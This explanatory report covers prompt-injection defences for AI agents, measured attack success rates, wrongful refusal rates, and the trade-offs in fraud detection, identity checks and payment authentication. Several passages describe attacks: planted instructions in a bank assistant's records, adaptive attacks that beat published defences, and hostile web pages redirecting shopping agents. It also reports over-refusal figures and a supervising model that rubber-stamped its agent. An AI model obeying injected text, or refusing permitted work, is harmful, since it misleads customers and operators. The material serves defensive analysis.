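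Those tests also use GPT-Red, so they have the same weakness as a fraud test that reuses the attack from training. The security company Gray Swan provides a more independent check. It collected 1,810 attacks from public contests and estimated the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed. The estimated chance was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic reports that, on a nearly identical collection, attacks on Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% within 15. Models have improved quickly. In late 2025, Gray Swan's attacks succeeded 33.6% of the time within ten attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The figure for Fable 5.1 is 0.7%, but the two tests used different attacks, so the comparison is rough.

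Low attack success rates on a fixed collection of attacks can go out of date. In July 2026, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported an attack success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts against Claude Opus 5. By September, Gray Swan had added new scenarios and hundreds of new attacks, and the rate for the same model was 4.8%. Other changes to the test may explain part of the rise.

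### Filters before and after the model

Operators can also add classifiers, which are separate models that check for problems. An input classifier checks what the agent is about to read, and an output classifier checks what it is about to say or do. An attack must then get past both, which helps to the extent that each catches attacks the other misses.

Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with and without these protections. In the coding and computer-use tests, the added protection was a classifier that checks incoming data for planted instructions. In the browser test, a second classifier also blocked dangerous actions. The attacker had 200 attempts at each task, or ten in the browser test:

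| Test | Successful attempts, no added classifiers | Successful attempts, with classifiers | Tasks broken at least once, with classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 9.26% | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Computer use | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Browser | 2.64% | 0% | 0 of 110 |

The classifiers stopped most of the coding attacks, but the stronger attacker still succeeded at least once on 36 of the 40 tasks. This is a harsh test, because Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same tasks. The perfect browser score comes from an easier test, which used attacks developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7.

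Weaknesses also cluster in certain tasks. If each attempt by the earlier coding attacker had the same 2.05% chance of success, 200 attempts per task would break more than 39 of the 40 tasks. It broke only 18, so some tasks must have been much easier to attack than others. A shop would want to know whether its refund process is one of the easier targets.

One safeguard created a new weak point. Fable 5.1 has a classifier that detects risky cybersecurity requests and passes them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier passed on about 64% of requests in the test with the stronger attacker, and every successful attack went through the older model. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable answered itself led to a successful attack. The two models received different requests, so this doesn't prove that Fable would have resisted every attack, but it shows that companies need to test the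 whole system, not only its best model.

Published claims about such defences need the same caution. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues defeated most of 12 published defences by adapting their attacks to each one.

### Wrongful refusals and unfinished tasks

Operators also need to measure how an agent treats honest requests. Anthropic tests this with harmless questions on sensitive subjects in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Fable 5.1 refused none of them when it ran without an operator's instructions, and 0.34% with the instructions Anthropic uses on its own chat site. The same instructions raised the share of harmful requests it handled safely from 94.67% to 99.53%, so in this test they made the model much safer while adding few wrongful refusals.

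The rates for a shop could be quite different, because these questions cover subjects such as drugs and elections, and none tests whether an agent wrongly refuses a refund. The test also leaves out the classifiers that normally run alongside the model, and these can block honest requests too.

Those classifiers can improve. Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, had about 55% fewer requests blocked in early use than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says the protection is just as strong, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The blocks concern cybersecurity and biology, and some were presumably correct, so the figure does not show how much wrongful refusals fell.

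A new model can also be easier to attack than the one it replaces. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol had become worse at resisting jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model help with something harmful. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* notes that the company adjusted which high-risk requests the two models refuse. A shop that upgrades its agent should therefore repeat its tests with both attacks and honest requests.

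A refusal rate doesn't count customers who get a polite but useless answer. Jain and colleagues measured helpfulness in a competition where teams built defences around a small open model, gpt-oss-20b. Another language model judged whether the defended agent had answered ordinary requests helpfully. The median team passed 96.6% of these tests on the first try and 99.1% within three. At the first-try rate, 340 of every 10,000 honest customers would have to ask again or give up.

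In the competition's final rounds, attackers still won 3,439 of 17,584 contests, or about 20%. The ordinary requests came from a separate set of practice scenarios, so the two rates cover different tasks. Few developers publish both rates for realistic refund or banking work, which makes it hard to tell how much a given defence reduces helpfulness.

### Limits outside the model

Operators often write limits into an agent's instructions, such as a rule to ask the customer before buying anything. OpenAI tested such a rule in simulated workplaces designed to invite mistakes. The rule reduced unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 6.8% to 4.3% for GPT-6 Astra. It did not reduce Astra's data leaks, which went from 4.3% to 4.5%.

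The rule helped, but each model still had to choose to follow it. A payment system that refuses every purchase without the customer's confirmation doesn't depend on that choice. For a refund, such a system might work as follows:

1. The agent proposes a refund for a particular order.
2. Ordinary software checks that the order belongs to the account the customer is logged in to, whatever the chat says about who the customer is.
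3. The software checks that the refund is no larger than the price paid, that nobody has already refunded the order and that the amount is below a cap.
4. It sends the money to the card used for the purchase, or passes larger requests to a member of staff.

With limits like these, the shop can calculate the most it could lose. Suppose an attacker controls $A$ accounts, each account can receive $n$ automatic refunds a day, the cap on each refund is $c$, and the shop stops all automatic refunds once they reach a daily budget $B$. Then

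$$\text{daily loss from automatic refunds} \le \min(A\,n\,c,\; B).$$

With one refund per account, a \$50 cap and a \$5,000 budget, an attacker with 40 accounts can take at most \$2,000 a day, and one with 1,000 accounts can take at most \$5,000. The formula doesn't include the chance of fooling the model, so the limit holds even if the model approves every request.

Training and classifiers can't give this guarantee. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and earns $v$, then $N$ attempts cost the shop $Npv$ on average. At a success rate of 0.1% and \$2,000 per refund, 10,000 attempts would cost an average of \$20,000. The attacker can increase that loss by making more attempts or finding a better attack, and a success rate measured last month doesn't limit either. Training and classifiers are still useful because they make losses within the limits rarer.

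A cap can also remove the reason to attack. If an account old enough to qualify for automatic refunds costs \$42, a single \$50 refund leaves a profit of only \$8, even if the agent approves every request. If fraudsters could reuse the account, the shop would need a lower cap or a longer wait between refunds.

Narrow permissions limit the data an attacker can get, just as caps limit the money. If the agent can read only the records of the customer who is logged in, nobody can get it to reveal another customer's address. This would not have stopped the attack on bunq's assistant, because the planted text was in the victim's own records and the fake request went back to the victim. Preventing that attack requires limits on the assistant's replies. For example, the app could remove every link the assistant writes and ask customers to log in only on a screen the assistant can't control.

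Staff who approve larger refunds should see the order, the delivery record and the customer's past refunds, because an agent that has accepted a customer's false story will probably repeat it in its summary. If a second model is the approver, it may simply agree with the agent, as the supervisor usually did in Project Vend.

Caps on payments don't limit what a company may owe for its agent's promises. The company can reduce that risk by letting the agent quote only prices and refunds that the company's software has already approved, and by having that software send the confirmation instead of the agent. If attackers use up a daily budget by noon, honest customers must wait for staff for the rest of the day, so the limits on each account need to be tight enough that a few fraudsters can't exhaust the budget.

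## Why do rare but honest cases cause so much trouble?

Any limit tight enough to stop fraudsters will sometimes stop an honest customer who looks like one. Many of these customers are edge cases, meaning their inputs are rare in the training data and the right answer differs from what the model's general pattern would predict.

A traveller's first large purchase abroad can look like a thief's. A recent immigrant may be a reliable borrower, but the lender sees only a nearly empty credit file. A liveness test may reject a real face in bad light. Someone who changed her name when she married may have a passport and a driving licence in different names, which can also be a sign of forgery. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between British customers and financial firms, lists a case in which a bank closed a woman's account instead of her twin sister's.

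### Why testing can't find them all

Suppose a bank tests its system on $n$ independent cases and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this perfect result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After a million cases without a failure, the bank can be fairly confident that the overall failure rate is below 0.0003%. But a segment of 1 customer in 10,000 supplies only about 100 of those cases, so its failure rate could still be as high as 3%. To lower that bound to 0.1%, the bank would need 3,000 cases from the segment, which would mean testing 30 million customers if it picked them at random.

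There are also too many segments to check. Twenty yes-or-no traits, such as whether the customer is abroad or has a new phone, give more than a million combinations. A test set of a million customers would average about one person per combination.

The same arithmetic applies to tests against attacks. *A-Live* (2026) describes a liveness test that looks for tiny muscle movements. On Apple devices, the test accepted none of 40,000 fakes, which gives an upper bound of 0.0075% on its rate of accepting fakes. On Android, it accepted 9 of 61,000. If one kind of fake made up 1 in 1,000 of the Apple trials, it had only 40 trials, and up to 7% of such fakes could still succeed. The bound also assumes independent trials, so thousands of repetitions of the same few tricks would be much weaker evidence.

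### Attackers look for the gap

A weakness in a small customer segment barely affects the average miss rate. Suppose an identity check misses 3% of attacks that imitate a segment of 1 in 10,000 customers, and 0.01% of all other attacks. If the test attacks imitate customers at random, the average miss rate is 0.0103%. An attacker who imitates only the weak segment succeeds 3% of the time, almost 300 times the average rate. Impostors gain a similar advantage over face matching when they choose victims who resemble them.

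Imitation also makes it hard to fix the problem for honest customers. Suppose a bank receives 100 honest first purchases abroad each day and 20 frauds that look the same. It starts approving all of them so that travellers can pay. Thieves notice and raise their attempts from 20 a day to 200. Two-thirds of these payments are now fraudulent, so the bank goes back to refusing them, and honest travellers again can't pay, though their behaviour hasn't changed.

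### Reacting too much and too little

Making a model harder to fool can make it worse at recognising real differences between customers. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, describe two opposite errors. A model makes a sensitivity error when it changes its answer although the right answer is still the same, and an invariance error when it keeps its answer although the right answer has changed.

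Adversarial training targets sensitivity errors by teaching a model to ignore changes up to some size $\varepsilon$. Let $\varepsilon^*(x)$ be the size of the smallest change to a record $x$ that alters the right answer. If $\varepsilon$ is larger than $\varepsilon^*(x)$, the model learns to ignore a change that matters. If $\varepsilon$ is smaller, a larger change that doesn't matter may still alter the model's answer. One limit can prevent both errors only if every harmless change is smaller than every meaningful one. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a measure of size with this property is as hard as solving the original classification task.

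Experiments with handwritten digits demonstrated the problem. Changing 20 pixels could turn a 3 into a 5, and models trained to resist small changes often still answered 3. One model was mathematically guaranteed to keep the correct label on at least 87% of test images, whatever changes an attacker made within a set limit. When researchers edited 50 images by hand within that limit, the model agreed with human judges on only 12% of them.

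On 100 images altered by a program, the model agreed with people 63% of the time. People saw a new digit in 37 of these images, but the model gave at least 33 of them their old label. The guarantee was mathematically correct, but it assumed the original label still applied.

Models trained to resist larger changes did worse on such images. Adding slightly rotated and shifted digits to the training data helped, but models trained against large changes still did worse than an undefended one. The measurements cover only digits, because no other image task had models that could resist large changes.

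A loan application can create the same conflict. Suppose a lender approves people who earn at least \$40,000, but some applicants overstate their income by up to \$10,000. The lender trains its model to refuse anyone who might be doing this, which in effect raises the bar to \$50,000. Two applicants who each earned \$32,000 last year now state an income of \$41,000:

| Applicant | Real income now | Bar at \$40,000 | Bar at \$50,000 | Bar at \$40,000, using payroll records |
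|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, after a raise | \$41,000 | Approve | Refuse | Approve |
| Dishonest, no raise | \$32,000 | Approve | Refuse | Refuse |

With the lower bar, the model makes a sensitivity error because a false number changes its answer about the dishonest applicant. With the higher bar, it makes an invariance error because it ignores a raise that made the honest applicant eligible. An \$8,000 raise is enough to change the right answer for someone earning \$32,000, but it is smaller than the \$10,000 increase the model has learned to ignore. No bar can separate two forms with the same number on them, so the lender needs evidence that the applicant can't easily fake.

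The risk grows with the size of the changes used in training. A model that learned to ignore changes of up to \$50,000 would ignore most real raises.

### Whose errors increase?

Adversarial training can also shift errors from one class to another. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, compared ordinary and adversarial training on CIFAR-10, which has equal numbers of pictures in each class. The table shows the error rates for the two hardest and two easiest classes:

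| Training and test | Cat | Dog | Car | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, unaltered images | 11.3% | 10.0% | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| Adversarial training, unaltered images | 34.8% | 26.9% | 6.1% | 6.4% |
| Adversarial training, attacked images | 82.7% | 66.4% | 34.3% | 40.8% |

With ordinary training, the attack fooled the model every time in all four classes. Adversarial training therefore protected cars much better than cats. It also added far more errors on ordinary pictures of cats than of cars.

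Xu and colleagues explain this using two classes, one of which varies more than the other. Suppose there are equal numbers of frauds and honest payments, and each group's scores follow a bell curve. Frauds average −2 with a standard deviation of 1, and honest payments average 2 with a standard deviation of 2. The model makes the fewest errors when it refuses payments that score below about −0.34. It then misses 4.8% of frauds and refuses 12.1% of honest payments.

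If an attack can move any score by 1, adversarial training treats the two averages as if they were −1 and 1, and the best threshold rises to about 0.24. On unaltered payments, the model now misses only 1.3% of frauds but refuses 18.9% of honest payments. It makes more errors on honest payments because their scores vary more, so more of them lie near the threshold. If fraud scores varied more, the extra errors would be missed frauds instead.

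These classes are types of pictures or payments, so the results don't establish that adversarial training harms particular groups of people. Rivas and Frank (2026) tested this more directly in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, using 45,222 records of American adults. Their models predicted whether someone earned more than \$50,000 without using the person's sex as an input. The attacks could change six numerical fields, including age and weekly working hours.

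The table gives the results for logistic regression. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of high earners and of other people whom the model classifies correctly. Each gap is the rate for men minus the rate for women, in percentage points:

| Training | Balanced accuracy | Gap in high-income predictions | The same gap under attack | Gap in recognising real high earners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
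| Ordinary | 76.45% | 18.95 | 23.85 | 12.21 |
| Adversarial | 74.02% | 18.48 | 19.18 | 17.32 |
| Adversarial, with a limit on the gap | 69.14% | 9.13 | 9.17 | −2.97 |

Adversarial training kept the attack from widening the gap in predictions by much, but it left the original gap almost unchanged. Among people who actually earned more than \$50,000, it increased the model's advantage for men.

Limiting the gap in predictions then reversed that advantage. The share of high-earning men the model recognised fell by 15.75 percentage points, while the share of high-earning women rose by 4.54 points, so the model became slightly more likely to miss the men. A neural network went from an 8.74-point advantage for men to an 8.70-point advantage for women. A lender that watched only its overall approval rates would miss such a reversal among the people who deserved approval.

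Each figure averages only three runs, and the gaps among high earners varied by four or five points between runs. The small reversal for logistic regression is therefore uncertain. The experiment also tested income prediction, and a real lending model could have a different pattern of errors.

### When an identity check rejects the right person

Identity checks can reject honest people because of their surroundings as well as their faces. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, tested nine commercial liveness systems on photographs of 634 volunteers, taken with three phone models. The vendors had aimed for a 1% rejection rate among real people.

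| Conditions | Systems that rejected under 3% on every phone | Predicted rejection rate for a typical system |
|---|---|---|
| Office light, with staff guidance | 7 of 9 | 1.4% |
| Bright room, automatic capture | 4 of 9 | 2.8% |
| Low light, with staff guidance | 1 of 9 | 5.4% |

The phone could matter more than the light. One system rejected nobody in office light, but in low light it rejected 66% of volunteers using an iPhone 14 and only 4% using a Samsung Galaxy S22. The average rejection rate would be a poor estimate of the risk for someone using that iPhone in a dark flat.

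Rejection rates were much higher in a US government study in which people completed the whole process on their own phones. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) reports results for 3,991 people and five unnamed services. The best service rejected 10.5% of honest users, and the worst 53.1%.

One service rejected 15.8% of participants overall but more than 21.3% of both Black participants and people with the darkest skin tones. Another rejected Asian American and Pacific Islander participants less often than its average. For the best service, the study found no group whose rejection rate clearly differed from the average. But the study's margin was 4.5 percentage points, so a group with a 14% rejection rate would still have counted as equal.

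The study left out people who gave up partway through, so the true rejection rates may be higher. It also didn't report how much fraud each service stopped, so a service with few false rejections may simply have been more lenient.

### Closed accounts

A wrong suspicion can harm someone much more than one failed payment would. According to the FCA's *Information on annual financial crime data return* (2026), a disclosure by Britain's financial regulator, firms ended 45,091 customer relationships over financial crime in 2016/17 and 453,230 in 2024/25. The number rose tenfold, but the figures don't show how many of the customers were honest or how many closures began with an alert from a model.

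Complaints reveal only some of the mistakes, because many people never complain. Today in the Markets reports almost 3,900 complaints about account closures in the year to April 2024, with 36% of rulings in the customer's favour. If all 3,900 complaints had been upheld at that rate, about 1,400 customers would have won. That equals 0.3% of the 408,218 relationships that firms ended over financial crime in 2023/24. The true share of mistakes could be much higher.

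The Channel Islands Financial Ombudsman describes how one large payment abroad triggered a high-risk marker on the account of a customer it calls Mr R. NatWest told him it was closing his account because he lived in a high-risk country, then apologised when he explained that he had only sent money there. It indicated it might keep the account open if he proved his address. After he sent the documents, it demanded that he raise his balance to £250,000, and eventually closed the account. The ombudsman's adjudicator sided with Mr R.

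*Locked out*, Lipson's investigation for the consumer group Which?, reports that winning a complaint very rarely reopens an account. A bank can also add a suspected fraudster to a database that hundreds of other firms check, so its false positives become evidence in other banks' decisions. Being listed can shut a person out of bank accounts, mortgages and phone contracts for up to six years.

People with little financial history have fewer alternatives. Britain created basic bank accounts for people who don't qualify for ordinary ones, but the FCA found that some providers declined up to 35.7% of applications, according to The Independent's *Key findings in the Financial Conduct Authority’s debanking report*.

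### Customers who send software to shop

AI shopping agents have created a new kind of edge case. An agent may compare dozens of shops in a minute and fill in a checkout form instantly, much like a program that tests stolen cards. Visa's *From bot to buyer* notes that agents often trigger the patterns that older fraud systems block. A shop that blocks every bot to keep out card testers now turns away real customers too.

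Since 2025, card networks have introduced ways for approved agents to identify themselves. Visa's is the Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's is Agent Pay. Both use Web Bot Auth, a method of signing web requests, as Lohe and Allen, in *Securing agentic commerce*, explain for the internet company Cloudflare. Finextra's *Deep dive the role of Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol in agentic commerce* describes the check roughly as follows:

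1. The agent signs its request with a secret key.
2. The shop looks up the matching public key in Visa's directory of approved agents.
3. If the signature is valid and recent, the shop knows which agent sent the request and that nobody has altered it.

The time limit makes it harder for an attacker to resend a copy of an old request. But a valid signature doesn't prove the cardholder wanted the purchase. A thief could give a stolen card to an approved agent, or a malicious web page could use prompt injection to make an honest customer's agent buy the wrong thing. Shops therefore still need to check the customer and the payment. In its guide for merchants, Mastercard treats recognising the consumer as a separate test from verifying the agent's signature.

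These schemes also create new edge cases. A customer who builds a personal shopping agent may not be listed in the directory, and the shop may treat the agent with more suspicion once most honest agents carry signatures.

### Remedies and how people can abuse them

A model can abstain by passing a case to a person or a step-up check instead of deciding it. Cases that score close to the threshold are the obvious ones to pass on, but a model can also be confidently wrong about an unfamiliar customer, so the bank should check how many similar customers it has seen. If it has seen 12 and all were honest, the 95% upper bound on the share of fraudsters among such customers is still 22%.

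When a system abstains on unusual cases and sends them to human reviewers, attackers can flood the review queue. Suppose reviewers can handle 1,000 cases a day and normally receive 800 unusual cases from honest customers. If a gang adds 1,000 strange applications in a day and reviewers pick cases at random, about 360 of the 800 honest customers will have to wait. Limiting how many reviews one device or payment account can trigger makes this attack more expensive.

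Collecting more data on a weak segment is much cheaper than testing millions of random customers. *Architectural Bias in Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) attributes higher liveness errors on darker skin to a lack of training examples and to how the skin reflects light. It cites earlier work in which FairSWAP, a method of adding training images, improved results across groups without weakening attack detection. Lenders have difficulty collecting such data because applicants they refuse never produce a repayment record.

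A small dataset is also easier to poison. Thirty fake records make up 0.003% of a million but 10% of a special collection of 300. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) cites evidence that giving a small group more weight can create another weakness by moving its members closer to the decision boundary, where smaller changes are enough to fool the model.

*Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) notes that a single threshold can produce unequal error rates across groups. Setting a different threshold for each group could also even out the errors, but attackers would then pose as members of the group with the most lenient threshold.

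Many customers whom liveness tests reject in the dark might pass if prompted to turn on a light or borrow another phone, though every retry also gives an impostor another chance. Other customers need a different route, such as showing their documents in person. Someone whose documents show different names could let the bank confirm the change with the office that registered it. Fatima and colleagues warn that alternatives to remote checks can be less convenient or easier to defraud, for example when they rely only on a name, birth date and social security number. An attacker will choose the weakest route, so the alternative has to be about as hard to fool as the check it replaces.

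Appeals can correct mistakes that the other remedies miss. The Financial Ombudsman Service found that the British bank Monzo had made the wrong decision in 34% of 3,372 fraud complaints, according to The Paypers' *Monzo wrongly rejected refunds to thousands of fraud victims*. This figure covers only disputes that customers escalated, so the bank's overall error rate was probably lower. But appeals are slow. The service resolved almost half of its cases within three months, according to its *Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year*, and three months is a long time to be without a bank account.

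To appeal effectively, customers need to know what they did to cause suspicion, but the same information can help a fraudster avoid detection next time. New British rules require banks to give 90 days' notice and an explanation when they close an account. The rules apply to contracts agreed from 28 April 2026, according to Which?'s *New rules to stop banks from unfairly closing your account*. However, O'Donnell (2026), in *Debanking skyrockets to record high as nearly 500,000 accounts shut down*, notes exemptions that let banks comply with financial crime rules. If a bank suspects an honest customer of crime, that customer may therefore still get no explanation.

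American banks must not reveal that they have sent the government a suspicious activity report, because this could warn a suspect. FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026) says banks may still discuss a suspicious payment's date, amount and parties, and tell a customer that suspected fraud may be the reason for closing an account. A bank could therefore name the payment and ask where the money came from without disclosing the model's threshold.

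Large numbers of weak complaints can also delay good ones. Since April 2025, professional representatives have paid the Financial Ombudsman Service £250 for each case after their first ten in a year. Complaints fell from 68,400 in the last quarter of 2024 to 47,300 a year later, according to City AM's *Banks ombudsman complaints slump after Treasury overhaul*. The share of complaints that customers won also fell, from 34% in 2024/25 to 30% in 2025/26. It should have risen if the fee had mainly removed weak complaints, although a change in the types of complaint could explain the fall.

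Fraudsters can appeal too, using forged documents. If one wins, the bank may label the case honest and train its next model on it. Before using a successful appeal as training data, the bank should confirm it with evidence the customer didn't supply, such as an employer's payroll record.

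## How much inconvenience should honest customers bear for security?

A lender that asked every applicant for payroll records would catch more liars but annoy everyone else. Whether a check is worthwhile depends on how much it inconveniences honest customers, how much fraud it stops and how likely the person is to be a fraudster. A bank that estimates all three can work out when to approve, check or refuse a payment.

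### Turning costs into thresholds

Suppose each fraud costs \$200, and each wrongful refusal costs \$10 in lost business, phone calls and annoyance. If a payment has probability $p$ of being fraudulent, approving it costs $200p$ on average and refusing it costs $10(1-p)$. Refusing is cheaper when

$$200p > 10(1-p) \quad\Rightarrow\quad p > \frac{10}{210} \approx 4.8\%.$$

At that threshold, 20 of every 21 customers the bank refuses are honest, but one fraud costs as much as 20 wrongful refusals.

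A step-up check gives the bank a third choice. Suppose a one-time code costs an honest customer \$0.50 in time and trouble, always lets that customer through and stops 80% of fraud. The average cost of checking a payment is then $0.5(1-p) + 0.2 \times 200p$. More generally, let $L$ be the cost of a fraud, $B$ the cost of a wrongful refusal, $c$ the cost of the check to an honest customer and $s$ the share of fraud that it stops. Checking is the cheapest choice when

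$$\frac{c}{c + sL} \;<\; p \;<\; \frac{B-c}{(B-c) + (1-s)L}.$$

With these numbers, the bank should check payments with a fraud probability between 0.31% and 19.2%. The code lets many honest customers complete payments that the bank would otherwise refuse, but it also inconveniences many whose payments the bank would otherwise approve at once.

The limits depend on how much money is at stake. The bank should start sending codes at a 3% probability of fraud if the fraud would cost \$20, but at 0.03% if it would cost \$2,000. If 5% of honest customers abandon the payment when they see the code, and each abandoned payment costs \$10, the average cost of the check doubles to \$1 and the lower limit doubles to 0.62%.

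All this assumes that the model is well calibrated and that no attacker has disguised the payment to lower its score.

### Why the balance doesn't stay put

Now suppose attackers learn to get past the code, perhaps by tricking customers into reading it out over the phone, so that it stops only 30% of fraud. The range in which checking is the best choice shrinks to between 0.83% and 6.4%. Take one group of 20,000 payments with a fraud probability of 0.5% and another of 1,000 payments with a probability of 10%:

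| | Code stops 80% of fraud | Code stops 30% of fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Best choice for the 20,000 payments | Check | Approve without checking |
| Frauds that get through in this group | 20 | 100 |
| Best choice for the 1,000 payments | Check | Refuse |
| Frauds that get through in this group | 20 | 0 |
| Honest customers refused | 0 | 900 |
| Total cost | \$18,400 | \$29,000 |

The honest customers haven't changed their behaviour, yet 900 of them can no longer pay. The bank is also right to let more fraud through, given these costs. If it kept sending codes to both groups, the total cost would be \$38,400.

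The new thresholds won't last either, because fraudsters will imitate the group that the bank has stopped checking. If this raises the group's fraud rate from 0.5% to 1%, the bank will again have reason to send those customers a code, even though the code is weaker than it was.

The two limits meet when $s = c/B$, which is 5% here. A code that stops less than 5% of fraud is never the cheapest choice, however risky the payment looks.

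### What stronger authentication did in Europe

Strong customer authentication requires two different kinds of proof, such as a password and a code sent to a phone. European rules introduced it in 2020, with exemptions for small contactless payments, trusted recipients and online payments that the bank itself assesses as low-risk. A provider that uses an exemption is liable if the payment turns out to be unauthorised, so it has to weigh customers' convenience against its own potential losses.

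In 2024, the fraud rate for card payments within the European Economic Area was twice as high without strong authentication as with it, according to the European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*. When the merchant's payment provider was outside the area, the rate was three times as high by value and four times as high by number of payments.

These figures support strong authentication, but they don't come from an experiment. Banks choose which payments to check, and the pattern is reversed for credit transfers, with more fraud among authenticated payments. The EBA and ECB attribute this to banks checking the larger and riskier transfers. Card fraud rates were also about 17 times as high for payments outside the area as for domestic ones. Authentication can't explain that whole gap, because payments outside the area had much higher fraud rates even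 when customers had authenticated them.

In the second half of 2024, fraud made up about 0.08% of the value of online card payments that banks had exempted from the check as low-risk. The rate for all card payments that year was 0.033%, though most of those took place in person, where fraud is rarer. The banks may still have been right to skip the check, because with the costs in the example above, a payment with a 0.08% chance of fraud should go through without a code.

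Fraudsters have meanwhile moved to attacks that the code was never meant to stop. Manipulation of the payer accounted for 74% of the value of credit-transfer fraud in 2024, up from 65% in 2023. Manipulated customers pass the check because they are making the payment themselves. If a code stops 80% of thieves but no manipulated customers, it will stop only 30% of all fraud attempts when manipulated customers account for 62.5% of them.

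Generative AI helps fraudsters pose convincingly as bank staff or police, according to The Paypers' *EPC 2026 fraud report* (2026). Susann Gäbler, head of fraud risk at Openbank in Germany, told Ifrim (2026) in an interview for *PSR fraud prevention* that strong authentication still works against stolen credentials but no longer shows that a payment is broadly secure.

The European figures cover payments and fraud. They don't include shoppers who gave up when the code didn't arrive, so they measure the benefit of authentication much better than the inconvenience it causes.

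### A check that bots pass more easily than people

CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that ask a visitor to read distorted letters or pick out pictures of buses, show how much less effective a security check can become over time. In a 2023 study by Andrew Searles and colleagues, 1,400 people solved 14,000 of them. For distorted text, people took roughly 9 to 15 seconds and were right 50% to 84% of the time, while bots from earlier research took less than a second and were right 99.8% of the time.

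In 2024, Andreas Plesner and colleagues built a program that solved every image challenge it encountered in Google's reCAPTCHA v2. They also found that reCAPTCHA relied heavily on cookies and browsing history to decide whether a visitor was human.

Many websites have since moved to checks that run in the background and examine the visitor's browser and device. They show a puzzle only to visitors who look suspicious, so most people never see one. The burden falls on visitors who block cookies or share a network with many others, while the puzzle barely hinders a bot that can solve it.

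### The costs that banks don't count

If the bank that handles 1,000,000 payments a day refuses every payment its model flags, the 200 frauds it misses cost \$40,000 a day, which appears in its accounts. The 9,980 honest payments it refuses cost \$99,800, at \$10 each, but its accounts don't record customers who switch to another card. A fraud manager whose bonus depends on fraud losses therefore has a reason to tighten the threshold even when that raises the total cost.

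Good independent figures on false declines are scarce, but in 2017 Roy Wedge and colleagues tested a new model on about 1.85 million card payments from a large bank. By adding features that described how each card had been used in the past, they cut false positives by 54% compared with the bank's existing system, and estimated the saving at €190,000. So some of the inconvenience to customers comes from weak models, and a bank can reduce it without accepting more fraud.

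Liability rules distort the balance as well, because a bank acts on the costs that it pays itself. With only two choices, approve or refuse, its threshold moves like this:

| What the bank pays | Cost of a fraud to the bank | Cost of a wrongful refusal to the bank | Bank refuses above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | \$200 | \$10 | 4.8% |
| 15% of fraud losses | \$30 | \$10 | 25% |
| All fraud losses, but only a tenth of the cost of refusals | \$200 | \$1 | 0.5% |

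A bank in the second row protects its customers too little, and one in the third row refuses far too many of them. European credit transfers look like the second row, since customers bore about 85% of the losses in 2024, compared with 38% for card payments, according to the EBA and ECB. The authorities suggest that some banks may treat every authenticated payment as authorised by the customer, which leaves the customer with the loss.

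A planned EU Payment Services Regulation would make providers liable when a fraudster impersonates them. The Paypers' *What PSD3 and PSR change for fraud prevention* (2026) reports that the EU is expected to ratify the regulation in late 2026 and apply it 21 months later.

### Britain makes the banks pay

Since October 2024, payment firms in Britain have had to reimburse eligible victims of authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal deceives someone into sending money to an account the victim doesn't control. Victims can get back up to £85,000 per claim, and the sending and receiving firms each pay half. Receiving firms had generally paid nothing before, so they had little financial reason to look for accounts collecting stolen money.

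Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) commissioned, found that in the first year the monthly value of these scams was about 21% below its 2023 average, a fall of £73 million a year. The share of losses that victims got back rose from 54% to 65%.

It is uncertain how much of the fall came from the new rule, because the rule applied to every firm at once and left no control group. Frontier Economics points out that fraud fell most at firms where it had been highest, since they had the most to gain from stronger controls. The five firms that had received the most fraud relative to their payments cut that rate by 52% to 94%. But this pattern is weaker evidence than it seems, because an unusually high rate tends to fall the next year anyway.

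The costs and benefits come out close to even once Frontier Economics includes its less certain estimates:

| Effect | £ million per year |
|---|---|
| Fall in domestic scams | +73 |
| Firms' extra spending on prevention, claims and reporting | −44 to −56 |
| Scams that victims haven't yet reported, if these fell at the same rate | +18 |
| Rise in international scams, if the rule caused it | −39 |
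| Total | −4 to +8 |

Frontier Economics thinks the true total is probably positive, because fraud would likely have grown without the rule. The table also leaves out the harm to honest customers from extra warnings, delays and blocked payments, on which Frontier found no reliable data. If the new controls delayed another million honest payments a month, and each delay cost the customer just £1, the harm would come to £12 million a year, more than the best total in the table.

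It is somewhat reassuring that people kept making more payments through Faster Payments, which carries most of these transfers, and that one provider's completion rates stayed broadly stable, although its data suggested that extra approval screens may put some customers off. But growth in total payments doesn't show how many people gave up. The inconvenience also fell mainly on unusual groups, including people sending money abroad or to cryptocurrency exchanges and customers whom banks considered potentially vulnerable.

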